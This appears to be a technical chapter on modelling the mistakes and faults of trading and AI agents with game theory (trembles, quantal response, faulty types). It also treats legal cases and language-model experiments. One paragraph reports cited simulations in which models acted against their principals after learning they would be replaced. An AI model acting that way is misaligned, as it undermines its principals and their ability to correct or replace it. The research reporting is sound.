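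Suppose Alice is a program. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both versions call, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean. This matters a great deal when looking for faults, because a fault can make a name misleading. In the bidding agent with the unit error, a variable called "price in dollars" might contain a number of dimes, and an inspector who trusts the name will miss the bug.

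### Tests a modeller can run

The following tests each eliminate some of the explanations:

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the same state | The action varies | Random choice, or a missing part of the state |
| | The action repeats | A goal, a plan or a lasting fault |
| Replay with more computation | The loss disappears | Too little computation |
| Replay without the other agent's messages | The loss disappears | Manipulation, or a deal the agent had reason to accept |
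| Replay with corrected data or memory | The loss disappears | A fault in the data or memory |
| Change the payoffs | The action never changes | A fixed rule, or a payoff the agent ignores |
| | The action changes in the right direction by the wrong amount | A fault in calculation or execution |
| | The action changes in the wrong direction | A sign error, or the opposite goal |
| Remove any future dealings | The loss disappears | A long-term plan |
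| Inspect logs and code | The agent reasoned well from a false belief | A fault in perception or memory |
| | The agent knew the facts and chose the loss | A goal, a plan or a faulty objective |
| Tell the owner | The owner repairs the behaviour | The action was against the principal's interest |
| | The owner leaves it alone | The action served the principal, or a repair would cost too much |

None of these tests fully overcomes Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because replays and changed payoffs only reveal more of the policy, and some strange goal will always fit the results. The tests are still useful because a modeller can reasonably dismiss a goal such as "bid exactly ten times what the item is worth".

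A replay has to restore everything that affected the decision, including memory, settings and the timing of other agents' actions. If two agents overspend a shared budget because both checked it at the same moment, replaying either one alone will not reproduce the problem. Changing one input at a time is usually more informative than an exact repeat. For example, someone could test the developer's account of Lobstar Wilde by restoring the agent's knowledge of its wallet and checking whether it still gives everything away.

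An agent that responds to changed payoffs can still have a fault. The bidder with the unit error raises its bid when its principal's value rises, but by ten times too much, which points to a conversion error. The seller with the sign error would switch to the high price if the low price began to bring in more. That switch would rule out the fixed rule and the taste for low prices, but the seller might still have the goal of losing money, so somebody would have to read the code or ask the owner.

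Logs are most useful if they record what an agent believed as well as what it did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends "interpretation logging", or recording what each agent inferred from the information it received. Investigators can then find when an agent formed a false belief. At Knight Capital, such a log would have shown that the router still counted completed orders as unfilled.

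The owner's reaction is the most direct evidence of the principal's interest, but it can be misleading. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured those prices but kept testing the software to prevent more errors, so honouring them did not show that he was happy with them. Repairs can also mislead, because an owner may abandon a deliberate strategy once somebody notices it. And an owner who dislikes the result will want to fix a badly chosen objective just as much as a coding error, so a repair is weak evidence of the cause.

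### When no line of code is wrong

These tests assume there is something definite to find. But with an agent built on a language model, the principal may not get what they asked for even if every line of code is correct. The Gradient Institute's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) calls one source of this problem the *specification-execution gap*, meaning the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it when it ran. The gap exists because the agent reasons about each situation as it arises, and nobody can write instructions that cover every case.

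The framework gives an invented example of an agent filling in missing information wrongly. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel near a conference. The chatbot gives a second agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. Because travellers are usually executives leaving from head office, the second agent assumes this one is too, and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

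Neither agent had an unusual goal. The framework classes the specification-execution gap as a "risk factor", a condition that makes failure more likely but is not itself a failure. This case also involves a fault, because nothing required the booking agent to ask about missing details. The framework's remedy is a form with a field for each detail, so that the agent stops and asks if a field is empty.

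It is often unclear whether the instruction or the model is at fault. One way to decide is to give the same instruction and background to several competent people. The defect is in the model if they understand what the principal meant, and in the instruction if they misunderstand it too.

Another test is to reword the instruction, since language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. If the behaviour disappears when the request is reworded, a misreading is more likely than a goal. Claude Sonnet 5's auction error looks like a misreading by this test, because it appeared when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rules. A behaviour that persists through many rewordings, and even after an explicit instruction to stop, probably comes from the model's training.

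A goal that nobody wrote into the agent is a serious possible explanation for surprising behaviour. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites simulations in which models acted against their principals after learning they were about to be replaced. In one of the studies it cites, models reliably avoided such behaviour only when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. A modeller who suspects such a goal can replay the scenario without the threat, since an agent that has only misread its instructions should still make the same mistake.

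A model's written reasoning is less conclusive evidence than ordinary code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that it may not match the strategy the model follows, but still considers it among the best evidence available. For some tasks, a model cannot reach the answer without writing down certain steps. The explanation an agent gives its principal is weaker evidence, because the agent usually composes it after the decision and can leave things out.

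### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what intentions to infer from a program's surprising price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing orders dwindled.

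B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that normally set prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. On 19 April the fallback took effect. The shortage of orders also led Quoine's system to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's.

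The programs made 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12.4 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about, or should have known about. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The trial judge ruled in 2019 that the relevant question was what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the program. In 2020 the Court of Appeal, by four judges to one, extended the period up to the moment of the contract, so that someone who discovers a mistake and leaves a program running to exploit it cannot claim not to have known. The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept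 his price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that.

They found that he had not. He had chosen the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had also reduced it twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. The trial judge had called the choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. They also held that the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

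Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought that the majority's test demanded too much. A programmer would fail it only if he foresaw the particular trades or believed that every trade at the fallback price must be a mistake. Mance would instead have asked what Boonen would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. Any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the contracts. The majority called this kind of test artificial, since the parties had chosen to let programs trade without anyone reviewing the deals.

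The judges drew different conclusions from an email that B2C2 sent to Quoine the morning after the trades, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance took it as proof that the error was obvious, while the majority thought it suggested that Boonen had not been planning to profit from an error. Both inferences are reasonable because they concern different questions. Mance's test is better for identifying a fault, and the majority's is better for identifying the goal of the party that gained from it.

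The majority's approach depends on the programs being deterministic: the same input always produces the same output. Boonen's intentions could stand in for his program's because it could do only what he had written. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when the program is not deterministic and no person is involved when the contract is made. With a language-model agent, the candidates include the company that trained the model and the owner who wrote its instructions, and possibly neither ever considered the price.

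## Modelling mistakes as random noise in each decision

A modeller who treats an agent's losing actions as mistakes needs a rule for when those mistakes happen. The simplest assumption is that they happen by chance, so the agent usually takes the best action but sometimes takes another. Economists worked out the mathematics of such mistakes long before it was needed for software.

### Trembles

A *tremble* is a small random chance that an agent takes an action it did not choose. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, used trembles to fix a defect in Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that no sensible agent would carry out. For example, an agent may threaten to do something ruinous if a rival undercuts it. If the rival believes the threat and never undercuts, the agent never has to act on it, so the threat doesn't reduce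 its payoff and can be part of an equilibrium. Trembles rule out such equilibria. When any action can happen by accident, every situation sometimes arises, so a foolish plan for any of them lowers the agent's expected payoff.

A *perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, that remain best responses when the agents tremble with some tiny probability. More exactly, there must be a sequence of strategy sets that converges to the equilibrium and gives every action a positive probability at every step. Each agent's equilibrium strategy must be a best response to the others' strategies at every step. Selten proved that every finite game has a perfect equilibrium if the players never forget what they knew or did earlier.

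Selten's definition puts no restriction on which trembles are likelier. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, showed why this matters. In his example, two agents each choose A, B or C, and both principals receive the same payoff:

| | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B | Other agent chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Agent chooses B | 0 | 0 | −7 |
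| Agent chooses C | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Both agents choosing A, both choosing B, and both choosing C are all Nash equilibria. Trembles rule out the last of these. If the other agent chooses C, then B and C both give a payoff of −7. But B gives a higher payoff whenever the other agent slips, so any chance of a slip makes B better than C.

Whether both agents can sensibly choose B depends on how likely each mistake is. Suppose the other agent intends to choose B but slips to A with probability x and to C with probability y. Choosing A then gives an average payoff of x − 9y, and choosing B gives −7y, so B is better if x is less than 2y. Selten's definition allows this, so B survives. But this assumes that an agent slips to C more than half as often as to A, which is odd because slipping from B to C lowers its payoff by about 7, while slipping from B to A lowers it by almost nothing.

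Myerson therefore required costlier mistakes to be rarer. In an *ε-proper* equilibrium, if action a pays less than action b, then

P(a) ≤ ε × P(b),

where ε is a small number. A *proper equilibrium* is the limit of these as ε shrinks to zero. In the example, slips to C become far rarer than slips to A, so A is the better choice and only the equilibrium that pays 1 survives. Myerson showed that every proper equilibrium is perfect and that at least one always exists.

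Guarding against trembles can leave both players worse off. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, gives a game with one Nash equilibrium where both players get a payoff of 2 and another where both get 1. Only the second is perfect. In the first, each player has another action that is just as good if the opponent plays as planned and better if the opponent slips. Once the players switch to these safer actions, they get 1 each.

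Perfect and proper equilibrium help a modeller choose among equilibria, but they do not predict how often an agent will make a mistake, because the trembles vanish in the limit. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that it is logically consistent to blame every irrational move on a tremble by an otherwise perfectly rational player, but questions whether it is realistic. On this theory, someone who saw Knight Capital's router send its first thousand unwanted orders would still expect the next order to be correct.

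A modeller can instead give the tremble a fixed probability, such as 1%. In the first-price auction described earlier, for example, the first agent bid 10 by mistake with probability p. A fixed tremble is easy to use, but it makes a mistake that costs a cent as likely as one that costs a million dollars.

### Quantal response

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a model in which the size of the loss matters and the mistakes do not vanish. In the usual version, called *logit*, an agent takes action a with probability

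P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff of action a and the sum runs over every available action b. The parameter λ (lambda) measures precision. When λ is 0, the agent chooses at random with equal probabilities. As λ grows, the agent concentrates on the actions with the highest payoffs.

With two actions, the formula becomes simpler. If the worse action pays d dollars less than the better one, the agent chooses it with probability

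1 / (1 + exp(λd)).

One way to derive this formula is to assume that the agent misjudges each payoff by a random amount, with a new error each time, and then takes the action that looks best. A large λ means small errors. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) stresses that these errors stay in the model, whereas Selten's trembles shrink to zero.

In a game, each agent's expected payoffs depend on how often the others make mistakes. A *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities in which each agent responds noisily to the others' actual noisy behaviour. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists, and that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero.

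### Solving a game at λ = 1.5

In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) works through a small game that McKelvey and Palfrey had used. Two players each choose option 1 or option 2. The first wants to match and the second wants to differ. The first player gets 1.114 cents if both choose option 1 and 0.2785 cents if both choose option 2. The second player gets 1.1141 cents if they differ. All other payoffs are zero.

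Let p be the probability that the first player chooses option 1, and q the probability that the second player does. In the only Nash equilibrium, p is 50% and q is 20%. At these values each player is indifferent between the two options, since 1.114 × 0.2 = 0.2785 × 0.8.

This cannot be a logit equilibrium. An indifferent player would choose each option half the time, so q would be 50% and not 20%. With λ at 1.5 per cent of payoff, the probabilities have to satisfy two equations:

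p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × [1.114q − 0.2785(1 − q)]))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × 1.1141 × [1 − 2p]))

The solution is p = 60.8% and q = 41.1%, which we can check by substituting each into the other's equation:

1. If the second player chooses option 1 with probability 41.1%, then option 1 earns the first player 0.457 cents on average and option 2 earns 0.164. The difference is 0.293. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.44, and the logit formula turns this into 60.8%.
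2. If the first player chooses option 1 with probability 60.8%, then option 1 earns the second player 0.436 cents and option 2 earns 0.678. The difference is −0.241. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −0.36, which the formula turns into 41.1%.

To find such a solution, Turocy recommends starting at λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and following the solution as λ rises. He warns against guessing a pair of probabilities and repeatedly feeding them through the equations.

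In the Nash equilibrium, the first player's large reward for matching on option 1 doesn't affect how often that player chooses it. In the logit equilibrium, which adds noise, the first player favours option 1, as most people would expect. When people played this game in an experiment, the first player chose option 1 in 52.7%, 57.3% and 61.0% of plays in three successive blocks. Turocy's fits reproduce the λ estimates of 1.85, 1.57 and 3.31 that McKelvey and Palfrey had published for these blocks.

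The last four rounds show how much such an estimate can depend on the fitting method. The first player chose option 1 in 45.5% of plays and the second in 28.5%. Turocy fitted λ by two methods. One finds the logit equilibrium closest to the data, and it gave a λ so large that it amounts to perfect rationality. The other takes the observed frequencies as given and measures how well each player responded to them. It gave a λ of 0, which means choosing purely at random. The first result arose because the frequencies were closer to the Nash equilibrium than to any noisier one, and the second because each player mostly chose the option that earned less against what the other was doing.

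Estimates from small samples are also unreliable. Turocy simulated players whose true λ was 1.5 and let them play 50 times. Across 100 repetitions of this simulation, the equilibrium method was right on average, but individual estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2.

### Why a bug does not behave like noise

Suppose an agent decides whether to accept deals and its λ is 1 per dollar. The logit formula gives the following chances of accepting a deal that loses money:

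| Loss if the agent accepts | Chance of accepting | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 38% | 19 cents |
| $1 | 27% | 27 cents |
| $2 | 12% | 24 cents |
| $5 | 0.7% | 3 cents |
| $20 | 2 in a billion | Almost nothing |

As the amount of money at stake grows, the chance of a mistake falls so fast that the average loss never exceeds 28 cents per decision, so an agent like this would be safest with the largest deals.

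An agent with a unit error, such as reading prices in dimes as prices in dollars or the reverse, is as likely to get a $20 decision wrong as a $2 one, and loses ten times as much when it does. Under the random-noise model with λ at 1 per dollar, a mistake as costly as Knight Capital's average bad trade, about $115, should happen about once in 10⁵⁰ decisions, but Knight's router made millions of them.

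The formula fails here because it assumes that the agent uses the right payoffs, but imprecisely. A unit error changes the payoffs the agent uses, so even an agent with a high λ can choose badly. A modeller who knows about the fault can replace the true payoffs in the formula with the agent's mistaken ones and use λ only for the remaining randomness. Independent noise also cannot represent a mistake that repeats in every decision or affects every agent running the same code.

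### What goes wrong when a modeller fits λ to a bug

A modeller who does not know about the fault may estimate λ from its effects. Suppose that a bug makes an agent choose wrongly in 1% of decisions, whatever the stakes, and that the modeller has data only on decisions where a mistake costs $20. The fitted λ solves

1 / (1 + exp(20λ)) = 0.01,

so λ = ln(99) / 20, or about 0.23 per dollar. For decisions where a mistake costs $2, this λ predicts an error rate of 1 / (1 + exp(0.46)), or 39%. The true rate is still 1%.

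Fitting to small decisions causes the opposite error, and it is more dangerous. If the modeller has data only on $2 decisions, λ comes out at about 2.3, and the model predicts that the agent will make a $20 mistake about once in 10²⁰ decisions. Using both kinds of decision does not solve the problem:

| Cost of a mistake | True error rate | Prediction fitted to $20 decisions | Prediction fitted to $2 decisions | Prediction fitted to equal numbers of both |
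|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1% | 39% | 1% | 11% |
| $20 | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in a billion |

The combined fit predicts the wrong error rate at both stakes, because no single λ can produce the same error rate at two different stakes. The $20 mistakes pull the fitted λ down, since each one is strong evidence against a high λ.

The modeller can check this by fitting λ separately to low-, medium- and high-stakes decisions. If the estimates are similar, the logit model may be adequate. If λ is inversely proportional to the stakes, the error rate does not depend on them, and a fixed tremble would describe the mistakes better.

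### Fitting λ to language models

A noise model seems to suit language models, since they normally generate text by random sampling. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) estimated λ for seven of them in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They released the paper in March 2026 and later retracted many of its results in a corrected version.

One of their games, Strategic Claim, is about bluffing. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims by the opponent to challenge. A higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 and the bluffer loses 4, while a false accusation costs the accuser 2 and earns the accused 2. Five models gave enough real answers for an estimate:

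| Model | λ in Strategic Claim | λ adjusted for the payoff range | Share of low numbers (1 to 3) on which it bluffed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 3.80 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 2.94 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 2.63 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 2.07 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 1.77 | 73% |

Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn against concluding from these values of λ that GPT-4o-mini is twice as rational as Claude Haiku. They calculated λ using payoffs from an earlier, simplified description of the game, which differ from the points the models were actually playing for. λ also depends on the payoff scale. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the λ that describes the same behaviour a tenth as large. Turocy's λ of 1.5 with payoffs in cents, for example, is the same as 150 with payoffs in dollars. Comparing values of λ from two games therefore requires first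 putting the payoffs in the same units.

A further problem is the *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word or part of a word. The model scores every candidate, divides the scores by the temperature, and then chooses with the same logit formula. A high temperature therefore has much the same effect as a low λ, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from choices alone. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected their main data at a temperature of 1. They also tried four temperatures with Claude Haiku, but ten games at each were too few to reveal a pattern.

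Their other estimates come from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Over 15 rounds, λ was approximately 0, the value for random choice, for all six models with usable data, even though they cooperated in 85% to 99.5% of rounds. This is probably because the payoff formula used in the fit usually favoured defection. The logit model cannot describe an agent that consistently prefers the action with the lower payoff, so the estimate stops at zero. A λ of zero can therefore mean that the modeller has the wrong payoffs or the wrong idea of the agent's goal.

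The seventh model, Kimi K2 Thinking, returned no answer in 1,498 of 1,920 moves in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning. The program that read the answers recorded each empty one as a defection, so the model's original λ of 1.10 measured the behaviour of that program. The first version of the paper therefore wrongly described Kimi K2 as timing its defections strategically. The same fault made Kimi K2 look like an expert in an auction, where the default for an unusable answer was the equilibrium bid.

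A deployed agent with the same software would really have defected, and its principal would have borne the consequences. But how often it defected would have depended on the length of the model's reasoning, not on the payoffs, so the logit formula would still have been the wrong model.

Even for models that did answer, λ predicted little. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested how well several theories predicted whether a model with a low number would bluff, using games they had not used for fitting. A single fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted this at least as well as QRE and every equilibrium they tried. For GPT-4o-mini, the fixed rate gave the actual choices a typical probability of 70%, while QRE gave them 50%, the same as a coin toss. Claude Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 than with a 1, although in the equilibrium they calculated, players always bluff with a 1 and never with a 3.

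### Mistakes that follow the wording

The logit formula contains only payoffs, so it predicts the same behaviour in any two games with the same payoffs. Language models often violate this prediction. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun rewrote the rules of Strategic Claim in a more formal style without changing the payoffs, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at 59%. The two versions also displayed the legal claims differently, so the style may not be the whole cause.

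Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found a similar effect when they gave six models, now outdated, the same tasks as people in earlier experiments. One task was a prisoner's dilemma with two equivalent descriptions: either there was a single round, or the game would continue after each round with probability zero. People cooperated in about 10% of cases under both descriptions. The models cooperated in 16% of cases under the single-round description and 33% under the probability-zero one. Most of the gap came from two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5% of the time when told there was one round, and every time when told that the chance of another round was zero. Payoff-based noise does not explain why cooperation should depend on this wording, and neither does a goal such as fairness, although such a goal could explain cooperation itself.

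Zheng and colleagues also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. People beat both programs, but the models beat one by 4.5 wins on average and lost to the other by 6.4, because they kept using the same rule after a loss even when it was failing. Random mistakes would have been harder to exploit, so a modeller who treated these mistakes as noise would underestimate how much the models could lose to an opponent that noticed the pattern.

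A more basic bias is to prefer an action because of its name. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three openly available models play games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. Swapping the labels showed that the models preferred the letter A, not whichever action came first in the list.

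The models had the information they needed to choose better. Sobotka and colleagues trained a simple statistical tool to read a model's estimate of the opponent's strategy from its internal activity. Choosing the best response to that estimate would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. The mistakes therefore arise at the choice step, where the logit model ought to work best, but a single λ would average the good choices of A with the poor choices of B and describe neither. A modeller could add a constant bonus for the label A to the payoff in the formula and estimate it along with λ. The problem is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between what the model estimated and what it chose nearly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

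### Mistakes that are not independent

In a logit equilibrium, each player's randomness is independent of everyone else's. If two agents each make a mistake 10% of the time, they make mistakes together 1% of the time. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, October 2026) drops the independence assumption.

Zhao and colleagues start from *correlated equilibrium*, in which an imaginary mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no player can expect to gain by disobeying. The mediator can coordinate the recommendations, as a traffic light does. For each player and each recommended action, Zhao and colleagues allow the expected gain from disobeying to be as large as a chosen amount, called the slack. Many patterns of joint behaviour usually satisfy these limits, so they select the most random one. This is an ordinary correlated equilibrium when the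 slack is zero, and when the slack is large enough, every combination of actions is equally likely.

They compared this model with logit QRE in twelve two-by-two games, using published data on people and 201,600 new decisions by six versions of GPT-5. Their measure of error is zero when the predicted frequencies exactly match the observed ones:

| Players | Error of the correlated model | Error of logit QRE |
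|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Two AI agents | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| One person and one AI agent | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The correlated model reduces the error by 57% for pairs of people but by only 3% for pairs of AI agents. Even these gains are easy to overrate, because Zhao and colleagues measured the model's fit on the same data they used to estimate it, and in a two-by-two game it has four adjustable slacks while logit QRE has only λ. The mixed pairs provide little evidence about correlation, because no person played an AI agent. The researchers instead combined the separate frequencies of people and AI agents as though their choices were independent, which favours logit QRE.

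More important for a modeller, logit QRE fits pairs of AI agents about 26 times worse than pairs of people in the same games. Allowing for correlation hardly improves the fit, so most of the misfit must have another source. The language-model biases described above are plausible sources, but Zhao and colleagues did not test for them.

### When random noise is the right model

The logit model suits an agent that makes many decisions between similar options and judges each option slightly wrongly, with a new error each time. An agent might buy 1,000 hours of computing a day, choosing for each hour between two sellers whose prices differ by 5 cents after allowing for quality. If the agent estimates quality imperfectly and its λ is 20 per dollar, it picks the worse seller 27% of the time and wastes about $13 a day. If the difference rises to 50 cents, the model predicts a mistake about once every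 three weeks.

A modeller can test that prediction by widening the price gap in a simulation. The error rate should fall steeply. If it levels off at, say, 1%, the agent probably has a fault besides the noise, and the modeller should add a fixed tremble of that size.

Random errors should also fall on both sides of the best action when mistakes in either direction are about equally harmful. In the second-price auctions that Zhu and colleagues ran, bidding slightly too low loses about as much as bidding slightly too high, so noise alone should produce similar numbers of both. The four older models' low bids therefore suggest a bias, which a modeller should estimate separately from λ.

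Finally, the logit model assumes that the agent's misjudgements are about as large in dollars on expensive items as on cheap ones. An agent that misjudges values by 10% is off by $1 on a $10 item and by $100 on a $1,000 item, so a λ fitted to cheap items will make the agent look far too careful with expensive ones. Measuring payoffs as a share of the item's price lets the same λ cover both, though it would not help with a false belief like Lobstar Wilde's.

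## Modelling faults that persist and faults that agents share

Since independent noise cannot represent a fault that persists or one that several agents share, a modeller needs other tools for both.

### What a mistake reveals about a program

Binmore noted in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that each move in a game with several moves may give the other players useful information. In the second part of that paper, Binmore (1988) explored modelling rational players as computing machines. If a player is a machine, an unexpected move is evidence about its program, which will also choose its next move.

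Binmore, an economist, was criticising *backward induction*, the usual way to solve a game with a fixed number of moves. It starts by finding the best final move, then finds the best move before that, and so on back to the start. His example was the Centipede, a game in which two players take turns either to take some money and end the game or to pass. Here is a version with three moves:

| Move | If the agent takes | If the agent passes |
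|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent A chooses | A gets $1, B gets $0 | B moves next |
| 2. Agent B chooses | A gets $0, B gets $2 | A moves next |
| 3. Agent A chooses | A gets $3, B gets $1 | A gets $2, B gets $4 |

At move 3, A would take, because $3 is more than $2. B can foresee this, so at move 2 it would take $2 rather than pass and end up with $1. A can foresee that too, so it takes $1 at the start.

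Suppose A passes at move 1 anyway. If this was a tremble, A will still take at move 3, so B should take its $2 now. But A may have passed because of a bug that makes it always pass, in which case B can get $4 by passing. If r is the probability of the bug, passing is better for B when 4r + (1 − r) > 2, or r > 1/3.

In a later restatement, *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore argues that B would be foolish to ignore evidence that A is irrational, and that this matters even if A never passes. A takes the $1 because of what it expects B would do if A passed, so a theory that cannot predict B's response to a mistake cannot explain why taking is rational. Robert Aumann had offered a formal proof that players follow backward induction if their rationality is common knowledge. Binmore objects that the proof, as Aumann himself insisted, implies nothing about what players would do after a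 deviation.

### The same average number of mistakes

Compare two agents that each make 100 decisions. One has a 1% chance of an error in every round. The other has a 1% chance of containing a bug that makes it err in every round, and otherwise makes no errors. Both make one error on average, but the distributions are very different:

| Errors in 100 rounds | 1% chance of an error in each round | 1% chance that the agent always errs |
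|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99% |
| One | 37% | 0% |
| Two | 18% | 0% |
| Three to 99 | 8% | 0% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 1% |

The best reply is different too. Suppose a trading partner gains $1 in each round without an error, loses $20 in each round with one, and can stop dealing at any time. Its expected total depends on how it responds to an error:

| Partner's strategy | 1% chance of an error in each round | 1% chance that the agent always errs |
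|---|---|---|
| Keep dealing whatever happens | $79 | $79 |
| Stop after the first error | $50 | $98.80 |

The partner should ignore errors that are independent, because the next round is as promising as the last, but should leave at once if the errors come from a lasting bug. A modeller who knows only the average error rate cannot tell which strategy is better or predict what a sensible partner will do.

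### Faulty types and updating

A *faulty type* is an agent that follows a fixed wrong rule throughout. The modeller gives each faulty type a *prior*, which is the probability that an agent is of that type before anyone has seen it act. The other agents then revise this probability as they watch, using Bayes' rule. If the prior is π, the faulty type makes a certain mistake with probability f, and a working agent makes it with probability w, then after one such mistake

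P(faulty) = πf / [πf + (1 − π)w].

Suppose 1% of agents have a fault that makes them err in every round, and the rest err in 1% of rounds. One error raises the probability that an agent has the fault from 1% to 50%, and a second error in a row raises it to 99%. If the fault causes errors in only 20% of rounds, one error raises the probability to 17% and two in a row raise it to 80%. Intermittent faults therefore take longer to recognise, and a partner may reasonably keep dealing with the agent for longer.

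The value of f also depends on the situation. Knight Capital's old Power Peg code ran only when an order carried a certain flag, so years of correct trading without the flag were no evidence that the code was safe. Other agents should be reassured by a clean record only to the extent that it includes situations where the fault would have appeared.

A modeller can include several faulty types, such as one that bids ten times too much and another that bids ten times too little. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior of zero, so it is wise to leave some probability for faults not on the list.

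### Leaving because somebody else might

The mere possibility of a faulty type can change what working agents do. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2011), Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern describe n agents who are bargaining. If everyone stays, each gets a payoff of 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and anyone who stays when someone else leaves gets 0.

Everyone staying is a Nash equilibrium and gives each agent the highest possible payoff. But Abraham and colleagues call it fragile, because a single agent that goes home ruins it for everyone who stays (in their terms, it is not even 1-immune). If each of the other agents has an independent probability q of leaving because of a fault, and working agents stay, then staying pays 2 only when all n − 1 others work. It is worth staying if

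2(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 1.

The highest acceptable fault rate falls quickly as the group grows:

| Agents in the group | Highest q at which staying pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |

With a fault rate of 1%, an agent in a group of ten expects 1.83 from staying, so it stays. In a group of 100 it expects only 0.74, so every working agent goes home and gets 1. In the 37% of cases where none of the 100 agents has a fault, each would have got 2 if they had all stayed.

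These thresholds are optimistic because they assume that working agents trust each other to stay. If some overestimate q and leave, the rest have more reason to leave too. A credible public estimate of the fault rate could therefore be valuable in itself.

### Agents that gain by imitating a fault

In the Centipede, a working agent can sometimes gain by imitating a faulty one. Suppose that 1% of agents in A's position always pass because of a bug and that the rest never slip. If working agents always took at move 1, a pass would prove that A had the bug, and B would pass too. A working agent could then pass at move 1 and take $3 at move 3. But if every working agent passed, B would learn nothing from a pass and would take its $2, leaving A with nothing.

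In equilibrium, a working A passes about 2% of the time. After a pass, B thinks there is a one-third chance of the bug, which makes taking and passing equally good for B. B passes one third of the time, so A expects $1 from passing, the same as from taking.

If the bug becomes rarer, working agents imitate it less often, but B still passes one third of the time when it gets the chance, even with a one-in-a-million bug. A model with no bug and no mistakes predicts that B would always take. Binmore finds an equilibrium with the same one-third probability in his own three-move Centipede and considers it more relevant than the backward-induction solution.

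A result about the prisoner's dilemma depends on similar reasoning. Suppose two agents play it for a known number of rounds. In each round, each agent gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. By backward induction, they defect in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they defect in it whatever happened earlier. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

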